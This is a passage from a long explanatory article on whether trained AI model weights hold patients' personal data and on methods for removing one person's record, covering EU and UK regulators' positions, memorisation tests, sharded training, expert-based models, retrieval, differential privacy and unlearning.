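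The ICO has published no finding on Foresight. Its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it received a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model and withheld part of the information. According to medConfidential's second-hand account of the outcome, the ICO accepted that NHS England was the "controller" of the data and that Health Data Research UK, the charity that arranged the researchers' access, was not, which removed the basis of the complaint. medConfidential also claims that the ICO, the charity and the preprint's authors all agree that the data are personal. No public document confirms this, but it fits the reported finding, because there is a controller in law only where personal data are being processed. Nothing in the account suggests that the ICO examined the weights.

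### When regulators would call weights anonymous

The European Data Protection Board rejected Hamburg's general answer five months after the discussion paper. Ireland's regulator had asked it when an AI model counts as anonymous, and in Opinion 28/2024 it replied that authorities must examine each model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and
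- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how well the model resists known attacks, and whether documents support the claim that the model is anonymous. A developer that can't document that claim may fail to meet its legal duties even if the claim is true.

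The Board also said that some models, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous because their purpose is to supply information about someone in the training data. The voice actor who withdraws consent therefore has a claim that covers the model itself, while a volunteer whose record was combined with 500,000 others may not.

Because the test depends on what people can do with a model, the same weights may pass in one setting and fail in another. Researchers in the Secure Data Environment work under contract, and NHS staff check whatever they take out. If NHS England published Foresight's weights, an assessment made inside the environment would no longer hold, because anyone could probe the weights for as long as they liked, using any information they already had about a patient.

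The ICO takes a position close to the Board's. It has long said in its guidance that models can contain personal data, sometimes by design. A support vector machine, an older kind of model, has to keep some of its training examples to work. In December 2024 the ICO also rejected some developers' claim that generative models don't store personal data, because these models may embed training data that people can retrieve. It has not given developers a numerical threshold, and its code of practice on AI was still in development in May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

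Whether weights count as personal data under European law may also come to depend more on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that whether pseudonymised data are personal depends on the means a particular recipient has to identify people. Stanford Law School points out that this reasoning assumes a fixed dataset, not a model that generates inferences. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change. Under such a test, a hospital that trained a model and still has the records might have to treat its weights as personal data, while a company that received only the weights might not. A patient's right to erasure might then not apply to the company's copy.

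### How researchers measure memorisation

Under the Board's test, a developer has to know whether the model has memorised anyone's record. Researchers usually check by giving a model the beginning of a training example and seeing whether it produces the rest. They call the example extractable if the model does.

A correct continuation may still be a coincidence, as Hamburg's authority pointed out. If a patient's record shows a new diagnosis of diabetes, a model that predicts a diabetes drug next has probably learned ordinary medicine. One way to rule this out is to plant a canary, a random detail that can't be inferred from the rest of the record. A model that gets canaries right more often than chance must have stored something about those particular records.

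Repetition makes memorisation more likely. In the one-weight model from earlier, a single 8 after the 4 moved the weight from 2 to 5. Two more 8s in a row would move it to 6.5 and then 7.25, and anyone who saw the weight could then guess the record fairly closely. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in language models. The models reproduced more of their training text when it appeared more often in the data, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer. One of them, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

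Unusual records are exposed for a different reason. A model can predict most of a typical patient's history from patterns it has learned from thousands of similar patients, so storing the details would barely reduce its error. No general pattern predicts a combination of diseases that only one patient has. The model can reduce its error on that record only by adjusting its weights to fit it, and few other records reverse that adjustment. The model is therefore most likely to reveal the records of the people with rare diseases whom Foresight's researchers were keen to include.

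In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of one book almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They got only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

These results disprove any general claim that weights can't contain training data, but they are weak evidence about the risk to one patient, because a famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web, while a medical record may appear only once. An older experiment is closer to the patient's situation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared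 in only one document each in the training data.

### Memorisation in models of health records

Researchers have only begun to apply these methods to health records. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, studied models that generate artificial patient records so that hospitals can share data without sharing real patients' histories. They compared the privacy tests four teams had run on such models. All four used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data, but each carried it out differently and reported only an overall score.

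An overall score can hide the people who are most at risk. Suppose a model has completely memorised the records of 100 patients out of a million and nothing specific about the rest, and each record carries a canary that is either A or B. The model gets all 100 right and half of the others by luck, so its accuracy is 50.005%. A developer who saw that figure would probably conclude that the model had memorised nobody's record. The European opinion's test is how likely it is that people's data can be extracted, and for those 100 patients it is close to certain.

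Stibbe and colleagues therefore propose a score for each patient. They attach a random label, A or B, to every record before training. Afterwards they show the model a patient's history and measure the probability $\pi$ that it gives to the correct label rather than the wrong one. The score is

$$\mu = 2\pi - 1$$

A score of 0 means the model assigns equal probability to the correct and wrong labels, 1 means it assigns a probability of 1 to the correct label, and −1 means it assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label.

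They tried this on a model with 49.5 million weights, which they deliberately overtrained on the records of only 1,000 hospital patients. The average score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others whose records were not used in training. The model was often very confident about the labels of the other patients too, but it was wrong as often as right. A model's confidence is therefore no evidence that it has memorized someone's record.

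The team also tested whether the model could reproduce the medical events themselves. It gave the model part of a patient's history and asked it to produce a later stretch of 100 tokens, each standing for a piece of the record. For patients in the training data, accuracy approached 100% as the team supplied more of the preceding history. For other patients, accuracy stayed low and improved only slightly.

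The experiment shows that a model of this kind can store whole medical histories and that the test can detect when it does. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the team set out to cause memorisation. The model had about 49,500 weights per patient. With the full set of about 230,000 patients it was designed for, it would have had about 215 per patient and far less room to store individual histories.

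Even this kind of evidence is missing for Foresight. When the project became public, its researchers had not yet tested whether the model memorised records, according to DESIblitz, and they lost access to it a month later. They can show that few people could access the model, which helps their case somewhat under the European test. But no one, including the researchers and NHS England, can yet show whether the weights contain any patient's record.

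UK Biobank's condition for sharing trained models is close to the European Board's standard, and canary scores could help researchers show that they meet it. But somebody has to add the labels before training, so the method can't be used on existing models such as Delphi-2M. For those models, researchers have to try to extract records instead, and compare how the model behaves on data from people inside and outside the training set.

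### What a model can infer from other people's records

A model may reveal something about a person without memorising anything about them. Genetic data give the clearest examples, because relatives share much of their DNA. Stanford Law School warns that family patterns can remain in a model even after a developer has perfectly removed one person's record.

People develop cystic fibrosis when they inherit two faulty copies of a gene. About 1 person in 25 in the UK is a carrier, with one faulty copy and no disease. Suppose a woman and her brother give their data to a research database that links relatives. The brother has the disease, so both parents almost certainly carry a faulty copy. The woman is healthy, which leaves three equally likely combinations of her parents' genes, two of which would make her a carrier. But her own genetic test shows no faulty copy.

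| What the model has to go on | Probability that she is a carrier |
|---|---|
| The general population | 4% |
| Her brother's record as well | 67% |
| Her own test result as well | 0% |

If she withdraws and the developer retrains the model from scratch without her record, the third row disappears but the second remains. The model now gives her a 67% chance of being a carrier, as it would have if she had never joined, so the removal is complete by the definition of influence used so far. But the model can still make a prediction about her genes, and in this case withdrawing has made that prediction worse and less favourable to her.

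Stanford Law School seems wrong to present such patterns as a limit of unlearning. Even perfect unlearning of her record would leave her brother's in the model, so better methods wouldn't help her. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training, wouldn't help either, because the prediction doesn't depend on her record.

The same thing happens between strangers who resemble each other. If a GP opt-out kept a patient's record out of Foresight, the model could still make a prediction about her when a doctor entered her history, because it would have learned from others of her age with the same diseases. Few people would say it had been trained on her data. Doctors have always applied what they learn from some patients to others.

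Stanford Law School asks whose right should prevail if one sibling agrees to share genetic data and the other asks for deletion. The developer can honor both choices about the records. The sister can withdraw hers while her brother leaves his in, since his consent covers only what the developer owes to him. The conflict is over predictions about her from his genes. He can't consent on her behalf to an insurer using his genes to set her premium, but deleting her own data won't prevent it. She would need a rule that forbids the insurer to use the prediction.

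## The view that withdrawal has to be built in before training

Whether weights are anyone's data would matter less if developers could easily remove a record from a model. Some computer scientists think developers often could, if they planned for it before training. On this view, withdrawal is hard mainly because developers usually mix everyone's records in one long training run and keep only the final weights.

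The one-weight model from earlier shows how planning can help. It was trained on the 4, the 8 and the 2, which moved its weight from 0 to 2, then 5, then 3.5. If the developer kept only the final weight and the records, it has to retrain from the beginning to remove the 8. If it also saved the weight after each record, it can go back to the saved 2 and train on the last record, which gives the same result as full retraining in one step. This saves almost nothing with three records, but it could save weeks with millions.

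A developer who tells contributors that they can leave at any time can plan for withdrawals. But designs that make withdrawal easier also have drawbacks, which affect everyone who relies on the model. Only 0.4% of UK Biobank's participants have fully withdrawn. If a hospital's model misses more tumours because its developer chose a design to accommodate so few people, patients who had nothing to do with the withdrawals are worse off. The case for planning ahead therefore depends on how serious each design's drawbacks are. The developer also has to decide before training. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), these designs can offer verifiable guarantees, but developers can't apply them to models they have already trained.

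### Sharded training

The best-known design is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the records at random into equal groups, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
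3. Within each shard, it adds the records in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote.

When someone withdraws, the developer finds the shard that contains their record, returns to the last weights saved before the slice with that record was added, and retrains from there. The models for the other shards were not trained on that record, so they stay as they are. With 20 equal shards, retraining one model from scratch would use 5% of the data. Starting from the saved weights reduces that work by only about a third on average.

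The saving shrinks quickly when several people leave, because their records are usually in different shards. If there are $S$ shards and the developer handles $K$ random requests together, the share of shards that it has to retrain is, on average,

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
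|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 158 | 19.99 | Almost 100% |

The last row is for 158 withdrawals, the number UK Biobank confirmed in the month after it found participants' data on sale. A developer who updated its model monthly would have had to retrain every shard, which takes at least as much computation as retraining an ordinary model. Handling the requests one at a time would have taken even more, since 158 retrainings at 5% each add up to almost eight full ones. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

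More shards would reduce the amount of retraining but would not improve the model's quality. With 1,000 shards, the same 158 requests would affect about 15% of them, but each model would be trained on data from only 500 of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, adds that the developer would have more models to train and store.

How much sharding reduces accuracy depends on the task. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures in 1,000 categories, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures with the right answer among the model's five best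 guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

Starting from a model that someone else has trained on public data recovers most of the accuracy lost to sharding. In a test with ten shards, the gap in the accuracy of the model's first guess was about four percentage points. But the sharding then covers only the data added afterwards, so people whose records are in the public data can't withdraw them this way.

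Rare diseases are a particular problem. If the developer spreads 200 patients with the same disease over 20 shards, each model is trained on about ten cases, which may be too few to learn from. If it puts all 200 in one shard, only one model learns about the disease, and the other 19 can outvote it. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) keeps each category of picture in a single shard so that removing the category affects only one model. It uses the most confident model's prediction instead of a majority vote, which avoids the problem of outvoting as long as the models that weren't trained on the disease aren't confident in a wrong answer.

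A developer could also put people who are likely to leave into the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested this but warned that it could make predictions less fair, since people from groups that models treat badly may be the most likely to leave. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead groups similar and influential records together. It reports that a typical request affects eight or nine of ten shards when records are assigned randomly, but only two to four with its grouping, or four to five according to another passage in the paper.

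The gain in time is much smaller. Their method took between 6.7% less and 6.4% more time than SISA to process a request. For one image model, a request took 81 minutes, longer than the 66 minutes it took to train all ten shards initially. S K and colleagues put full retraining at eight to ten hours, which is hard to reconcile with the 66 minutes.

They also use distillation from the unaffected models to help retrain the affected ones. This improves accuracy but breaks the isolation that made removal simple. Suppose model A helps retrain model B, and a person in A's shard then withdraws. B has learned indirectly from that person's record, so the developer must retrain both. S K and colleagues prove that retraining every model in such a chain restores the guarantee, but the chains grow as more people withdraw.

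Their largest model has only 11.2 million weights. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes designs like SISA as rarely practical for modern language models, because they need special training systems and far more storage. Sharding therefore seems best suited to small models with occasional withdrawals, though small models are also the easiest to retrain in full.

### One expert for each data owner

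FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), separates data by owner instead of at random. It is a "mixture of experts", a model in which some layers contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router selects which experts process each piece of text.

Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo's experts can come from organisations that never share their data:

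1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text, then freezes it.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds one new expert. The owner trains only this expert and its row of numbers in the router, using its own data.
3. Ai2 puts the experts side by side and stacks their rows to form the complete router.

If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and $r_i$ is the router's row for expert $i$, the model scores each expert by multiplying $r_i$ by $x$. It runs the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. To remove an owner, Ai2 deletes their expert and its row. The shared weights stayed frozen throughout and the other owners trained separately, so the remaining model is the same as if the owner had never joined.

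Ai2 can improve the router by briefly training all its rows together on public text that resembles each owner's data. The rows then adjust to one another, so strictly speaking a trace of an expert could remain in them even after the expert is removed. Ai2 could avoid this by repeating the training after each removal or by skipping it altogether.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, which mostly stood in for data that real owners keep private. Averaged over 31 tasks, the public model scored 42.4 and the combined model 52.4, or 51.3 without the extra router training. The best rival method of combining separately trained models scored 47.6. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Even on news, the full model had only a small lead over the public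 model to lose, scoring 80.7 against 76.0.

They also tested whether someone could extract an owner's data from the weights. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and generated ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
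| Public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model with further training on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

The public model's 0.1% measures coincidence, the possibility that Hamburg's data protection authority raised. The other 0.6%, about 60 documents, probably does come from training. Shi and colleagues therefore advise owners of private data to use differential privacy when they train their experts.

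Ai2 (2025) hopes that healthcare and government organisations will use FlexOlmo, and Ai2's head, Ali Farhadi, says that an owner, here meaning an organisation, could opt out "without any major damage". If a hospital contributes an expert trained on 100,000 patients' records, it can remove that expert at any time. A patient who withdraws has no expert of her own to remove, so the hospital would have to train a new one without her record and send it to Ai2. In Ai2's tests, training an expert took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed. The design therefore reduces the computation needed to withdraw her record, but she depends on the hospital to do it.

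Giving each person a separate expert wouldn't work. Each of FlexOlmo's added experts has more than 4 billion weights, so UK Biobank's 500,000 participants would need about two quadrillion weights. *FlexMoRE* (2026) adapts the design to much smaller experts, which would allow more owners to take part. But a model can't learn much about heart disease from one patient, and most of the value of health records comes from combining them.

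Later work has also complicated removal. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the design to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use software tools. Keeping the shared weights frozen no longer worked. An expert for using tools scored 20.3 with them frozen and 46.4 when some of them could change. The team therefore updated a separate copy of the shared weights while training each expert, then averaged the copies. Dropping an expert from the combined model would not remove its influence on that average.

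A developer who had kept the separate copies could solve this the same way as the researcher who kept the sum of the five ages. It could average the remaining copies and retrain the router, and Morrison and colleagues found that this retraining needs only 5% of the instruction data. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a similar choice between keeping the full average and updating it as experts leave, and favors keeping it unless the developer needs perfect unlearning. Whether an owner can withdraw completely may therefore depend on whether the developer kept the separate copies.

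Developers can't get the same result by deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. *EMO* (2026) found that performance fell by more than 10% when such a model kept only 32 of its 128 experts, even for a narrow set of tasks. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) looked for groups of experts responsible for particular skills or languages in a large model and found one clear case, for Arabic. The other apparent groups were entangled. If a model has no separate part for mathematics, it probably doesn't have one for a particular hospital's patients either.

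### Records the model looks up

A developer can also keep contributors' records out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the records stay in a database. When a user asks a question, software searches the database and gives the model the question along with the most relevant records, and the model writes an answer. If a contributor withdraws, the developer deletes the record, and later searches can't find it. The developer doesn't have to change the weights, because the record never affected them.

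*Customized Retrieval-Augmented Generation with LLM for Debiasing Recommendation Unlearning* (2025) applies this kind of design to recommendations, such as which film to watch next. A language model works from each user's own history, so removing something from one history doesn't change anyone else's recommendations. On three datasets, the system handled deletions on average 1.5, 4.4 and 7.1 times faster than the next best method. A developer who instead divides such data into ten shards and trains a model on each will almost certainly have to retrain all ten models to delete 100 random entries.

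Deleting a contributor's record from the database works only if no copies exist elsewhere. The software may have copied it into a search index, a backup or a log of past questions and answers. The logs matter most, because developers like to use them for training. If a company trains on conversations that users have rated, as OpenAI may, a record that appears in one of them could end up in the model's weights. A developer who offers retrieval as a route to withdrawal therefore has to exclude these logs from fine-tuning, or at least record which contributors' data each log contains.

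Retrieval also exposes people more while their records remain in the system. A model trained on 500,000 records may reveal nothing about any one of them, but a retrieval system gives the model actual records every time it answers. The developer has to control who may ask what, and a mistake could show one patient's history to another.

Retrieval also doesn't suit every task. It works well when the answer is in a few documents, such as when a doctor asks what a patient's last scan showed. Foresight's task was to predict diagnoses from patterns across 57 million people, and no model can read that many histories each time a doctor asks a question. A simpler system could find the hundred patients most similar to the one being treated and report what happened to them, which would make withdrawal easy. But it would probably predict less well, especially for patients who resemble few others.

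### Limiting everyone's influence from the start

Differential privacy doesn't remove anyone's record. It limits in advance how much any record can affect the result, so that a model trained with a person's data is hard to tell apart from one trained without it. The strength of the limit depends on a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. A training procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every possible result $O$,

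$$P[A(D_1) = O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[A(D_2) = O]$$

Adding or removing a person can't change the probability of any result if $\varepsilon = 0$, and can make a result at most 2.72 times more or less likely if $\varepsilon = 1$.

The guarantee requires some randomness. Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives the example of a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. If it lands on tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. Nobody can be sure what a single "yes" means, but a researcher with a thousand answers can estimate how common drug use is.

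For a trained model, the definition limits what an observer can learn about whether a person took part, even if the observer knows everybody else's record. Seeing the model can multiply the observer's odds that the person took part by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an observer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can end up with odds of at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%.

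| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

To train a neural network with differential privacy, the developer limits how far any one example can move the weights in each step, then adds random noise to the step. Both measures make it harder for the model to learn. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight language model that Google trained this way from the start. The team tested the model on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, but found some in every ordinary model in the same family. However, VaultGemma was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On one set of trivia questions it scored 11, while an ordinary Google model of the same size scored 40.

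VaultGemma's guarantee also covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than each person. Epsilon is at most 2 for one sequence, apart from a tiny probability that the limit fails. If a person's data fill five sequences, the limit for that person rises to 10, which could let someone be almost certain whether the data were used in training. A developer of a health model would need to treat all of one patient's data as a single unit and add more noise to get the same epsilon.

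NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use differential privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2025) describes a use closer to withdrawal. An unnamed insurance company has to delete customers' records when a retention period ends or when customers ask. It works with a company called Oblivious to produce summaries and trends using differential privacy, then deletes the individual records and keeps the summaries. A customer who asked the insurer to forget her would still have a small, limited influence on those summaries.

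Bourtoule and colleagues say this isn't enough to respect her request. In their view, unlearning means that a record has no influence at all. That would require an epsilon of 0, and a model with an epsilon of 0 can't learn anything from its data. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) offers a standard that is less strict in one respect. After a person asks for erasure, what the developer still holds should be similar to what it would have held if she had never contributed. Because this standard allows a small difference, a developer who deletes her source record and keeps a differentially private model could arguably meet it.

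The answer seems to depend on why she is leaving. If she fears exposure, differential privacy with a low epsilon protects her better than removal would, because it works from the first day and she doesn't have to ask. If she objects to insurers pricing risk with the model, it doesn't help her. Differential privacy makes her withdrawal matter less but doesn't carry it out, because the developer limited her influence before she made any decision and would have done the same if she had stayed.

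Differential privacy also guarantees little for groups. If each of the 200 patients with a rare disease has an epsilon of 1, the limit on their combined influence is an epsilon of 200, which is no practical limit. This is unavoidable, since a model that would barely change without the data from all 200 couldn't have learned much about their disease.

Exact removal can itself harm privacy, which is a reason to want differential privacy as well. If a researcher publishes the mean age of the five people from earlier both before and after one of them withdraws, anyone who knows the group sizes can work out the age of the person who left. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show that people who stay can be exposed too. For example, the researcher might publish the median, or middle value, instead of the mean. The median age of all five people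 is 50. If the 70-year-old leaves and the researcher uses the lower of the two middle values as the new median, it becomes 40, which reveals the age of someone who stayed.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that for one specially constructed task, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the updated results. A differentially private method could complete the same task safely if no records were deleted. The example shows that perfect removal and privacy can conflict, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't show that ordinary medical models leak this way.

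Adding differential privacy to every new version would help only up to a point, because the epsilons add up. If a developer releases a new model every month with an epsilon of 1, the total after a year is 12 for someone whose record is in all of them, which allows near certainty about whether the record was used. Retraining often to honor withdrawals therefore weakens the guarantee for everyone still in the data, unless the developer adds more noise each time. Retraining once or twice a year would be a reasonable compromise, though people who withdraw would have to wait longer.

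### Keeping every copy within reach

Even with these designs, a developer can't change the copies of a model that other people hold. Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights, so if an owner opted out of a published version, Ai2 could remove that owner's expert only from its own copy.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) avoids this by keeping models inside its secure computer environment, where researchers can use data from long-running population studies linked to other records. They may use AI methods there if the project has ethical approval and the risk of disclosure is low. Under the policy of May 2026, they may not take any model out or bring in one that is already fully or partly trained. UK LLC's stated concerns are security, disclosure and biased results, but the policy also keeps every model trained on a participant's record in one place. If the participant withdraws,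 UK LLC could find those models and have them retrained or deleted.

Containment makes removal possible, but someone still has to do it. UK LLC would need to know which models used which participants' data and have a rule for what happens to those models when someone leaves. NHS England also kept Foresight in a secure environment, but this didn't remove anyone's record from the weights.

Patients may lose the most under this design. A hospital can't use a model that never leaves the environment, so the research can help patients only through the findings UK LLC lets researchers publish. Researchers also can't start from a model trained on public data, an approach that recovered most of the lost accuracy in the sharding experiments. UK LLC keeps the policy under review and expects to broaden what researchers may bring in, but it doesn't predict any loosening of the limits on what they may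 take out.

A less restrictive arrangement would keep the weights inside and let hospitals send questions to the model. The operator could replace the model after a withdrawal, and every hospital would get the new version at once. But the operator would have to limit the number of questions, because anyone who collected enough answers could use them to train a copy outside.

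## Whether one person's influence can be removed after training

A developer that didn't plan for withdrawals before training has two options when someone withdraws consent. It can train a new model without that person's record, which removes that person's influence but may be too expensive. Or it can adjust the existing model's weights until the record no longer influences the model, which is usually cheaper but requires a way to tell when that point has been reached.

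### Exact, approximate and certified removal

Because training involves chance, retraining without the record could produce a range of models, and unlearning aims to match that whole range. Exact unlearning, as Ginart and colleagues defined it, requires a perfect match, which *Position* describes as rarely attainable for large models. Approximate unlearning allows a gap below a stated tolerance. The developer also has to say how it measures the gap, because two models can have very different weights and still give nearly the same answers.

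Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a mathematical proof that the gap is small. He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, give the usual form. Let $U$ be the model after unlearning, $R$ a model retrained without the record, and $T$ any set of possible models. Then both of these must hold:

$$P[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[R \in T] + \delta$$

$$P[R \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[U \in T] + \delta$$

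This guarantee resembles differential privacy, but it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and does not cover the model people used before the withdrawal. Suppose a patient's record contains an unusual diagnosis that only 1% of retrained models would predict from the rest of the record. If $\delta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, at most 1.1% of unlearned models can predict it. The limit rises to 2.7% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and to above 99% when $\varepsilon$ is 5, which is almost no guarantee. A nonzero $\delta$ allows a small extra probability, such as one in a million.

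The standard also limits how badly the model may do on the withdrawn record. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives this limit. Retrained models usually do well on typical patients because they have learned from similar ones. If they would get a typical patient's diagnosis wrong 10% of the time, an unlearned model with $\varepsilon = 1$ may get it wrong at most 27% of the time. A developer who makes the model fail on that patient every time therefore violates the standard, and the unusual failure could itself reveal that the patient was once in the data.

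### What retraining costs

Retraining from scratch meets the exact standard for any kind of model, and the developer doesn't have to prove anything about how the weights behave. The developer needs the remaining records, the training software and the identity of the person who left, but doesn't need the withdrawn record and can delete it before retraining.

Retraining many biobank models takes a modest amount of computing time. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* describes models that used Estonian Biobank data to look for links between genes and traits. Training one model took seven to nine hours on a single graphics processor, and training the ten models used for each trait took 70 to 90 hours, which a research group could repeat every month.

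Sometimes there is no influence to remove from a model's weights, because the person's data was used only to test the model. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes how Delphi-2M, a model that predicts diseases, was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested on data from another 100,639. Training never adjusted the weights to fit the second group's records, so if someone in that group withdraws, the developer can delete their record and leave the weights alone. A developer should check which group a person was in before trying to remove their influence.

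Some researchers dismiss retraining too quickly. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, call it impractical in healthcare because hospitals have limited hardware and requests may be frequent. Yet one of their own models, which detects Covid-19 from blood tests and vital signs, has only two layers, and they retrained it repeatedly as a baseline for other methods. The developer who supplied such a model probably has the staff to retrain it, even if the hospital might not.

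For language models as expensive as GPT-4, the objection is much stronger, and *Position* adds that a developer may no longer have the original training setup or a full record of where its data came from. But contributors' data often enter a language model only at a late stage, when a hospital or company fine-tunes a general model on its own records. The developer can then return to the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the contributor's record. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports putting a model with 14 billion weights through four stages of fine-tuning in about a day on four processors. Repeating the fine-tuning this way removes the record's influence completely, unless the general model was also trained on it.

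Honoring a withdrawal also costs less than the price of a training run suggests. Porter and colleagues describe replacing models as a normal part of clinical practice. If a hospital trains a new model every January anyway, leaving out everyone who withdrew during the year costs almost nothing. The only real cost would come from an extra run, such as one in July to cut the longest wait from a year to six months. These savings depend on training the January model from fresh weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of large language models commonly fine-tune an existing model to improve it because training from scratch has become so expensive.

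### Three ways to adjust the weights

The first method estimates how far the record moved the weights and moves them back. Researchers call it an influence-function or Newton update. He and colleagues give this formula for removing $m$ records out of $n$:

$$w' = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\, H^{-1} g$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the current weights and $w'$ for the new ones. The slope $g$ is how fast the average error on the withdrawn records changes as the weights change. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error on the remaining records curves, which determines how far the weights would move once the withdrawn records no longer affected them.

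The five ages from earlier are a simple example of the formula. If each person's error is half the squared distance between the single weight and their age, the weight with the smallest total error is the mean, 50. At 50, the slope of the 70-year-old's error is 50 − 70 = −20, and the curvature is 1. Removing that person's record leaves four others, so the fraction is 1/4. The formula therefore changes the weight by 1/4 × −20 = −5, to 45, which is exactly the mean of the other four ages.

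The answer is exact because this error curve is a parabola, whose curvature is the same everywhere. For other models the curvature changes as the weights move, so the formula gives only an estimate. The formula also requires an error curve with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Another difficulty is the size of $H$, which has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. *SoK* describes ways around this, including methods that calculate what they need from $H$ without building the whole matrix.

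Fine-tuning on the remaining data is simpler. The developer starts from the current weights and keeps training without the withdrawn record, and the record's influence gradually fades. For models whose error has a single lowest point, this can lead to a certified result. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) sets out a version called "descent to delete". The developer trains on the remaining records until the slope of the error falls below a small number $\Delta$, then adds random noise to every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of

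$$\sigma = \frac{2\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

where $\lambda$ is the least that the error curves in any direction. The noise hides whatever small difference remains between these weights and retrained ones. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise, unless the developer trains for longer to make $\Delta$ smaller.

Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. *SoK* describes newer certified methods that fine-tune deep networks with noise, but they depend on further assumptions. Guaranteeing removal from deep networks without retraining them was still an open problem according to *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024). When a developer says it removed a record from a large model by fine-tuning, it is therefore usually relying on tests rather than a proof.

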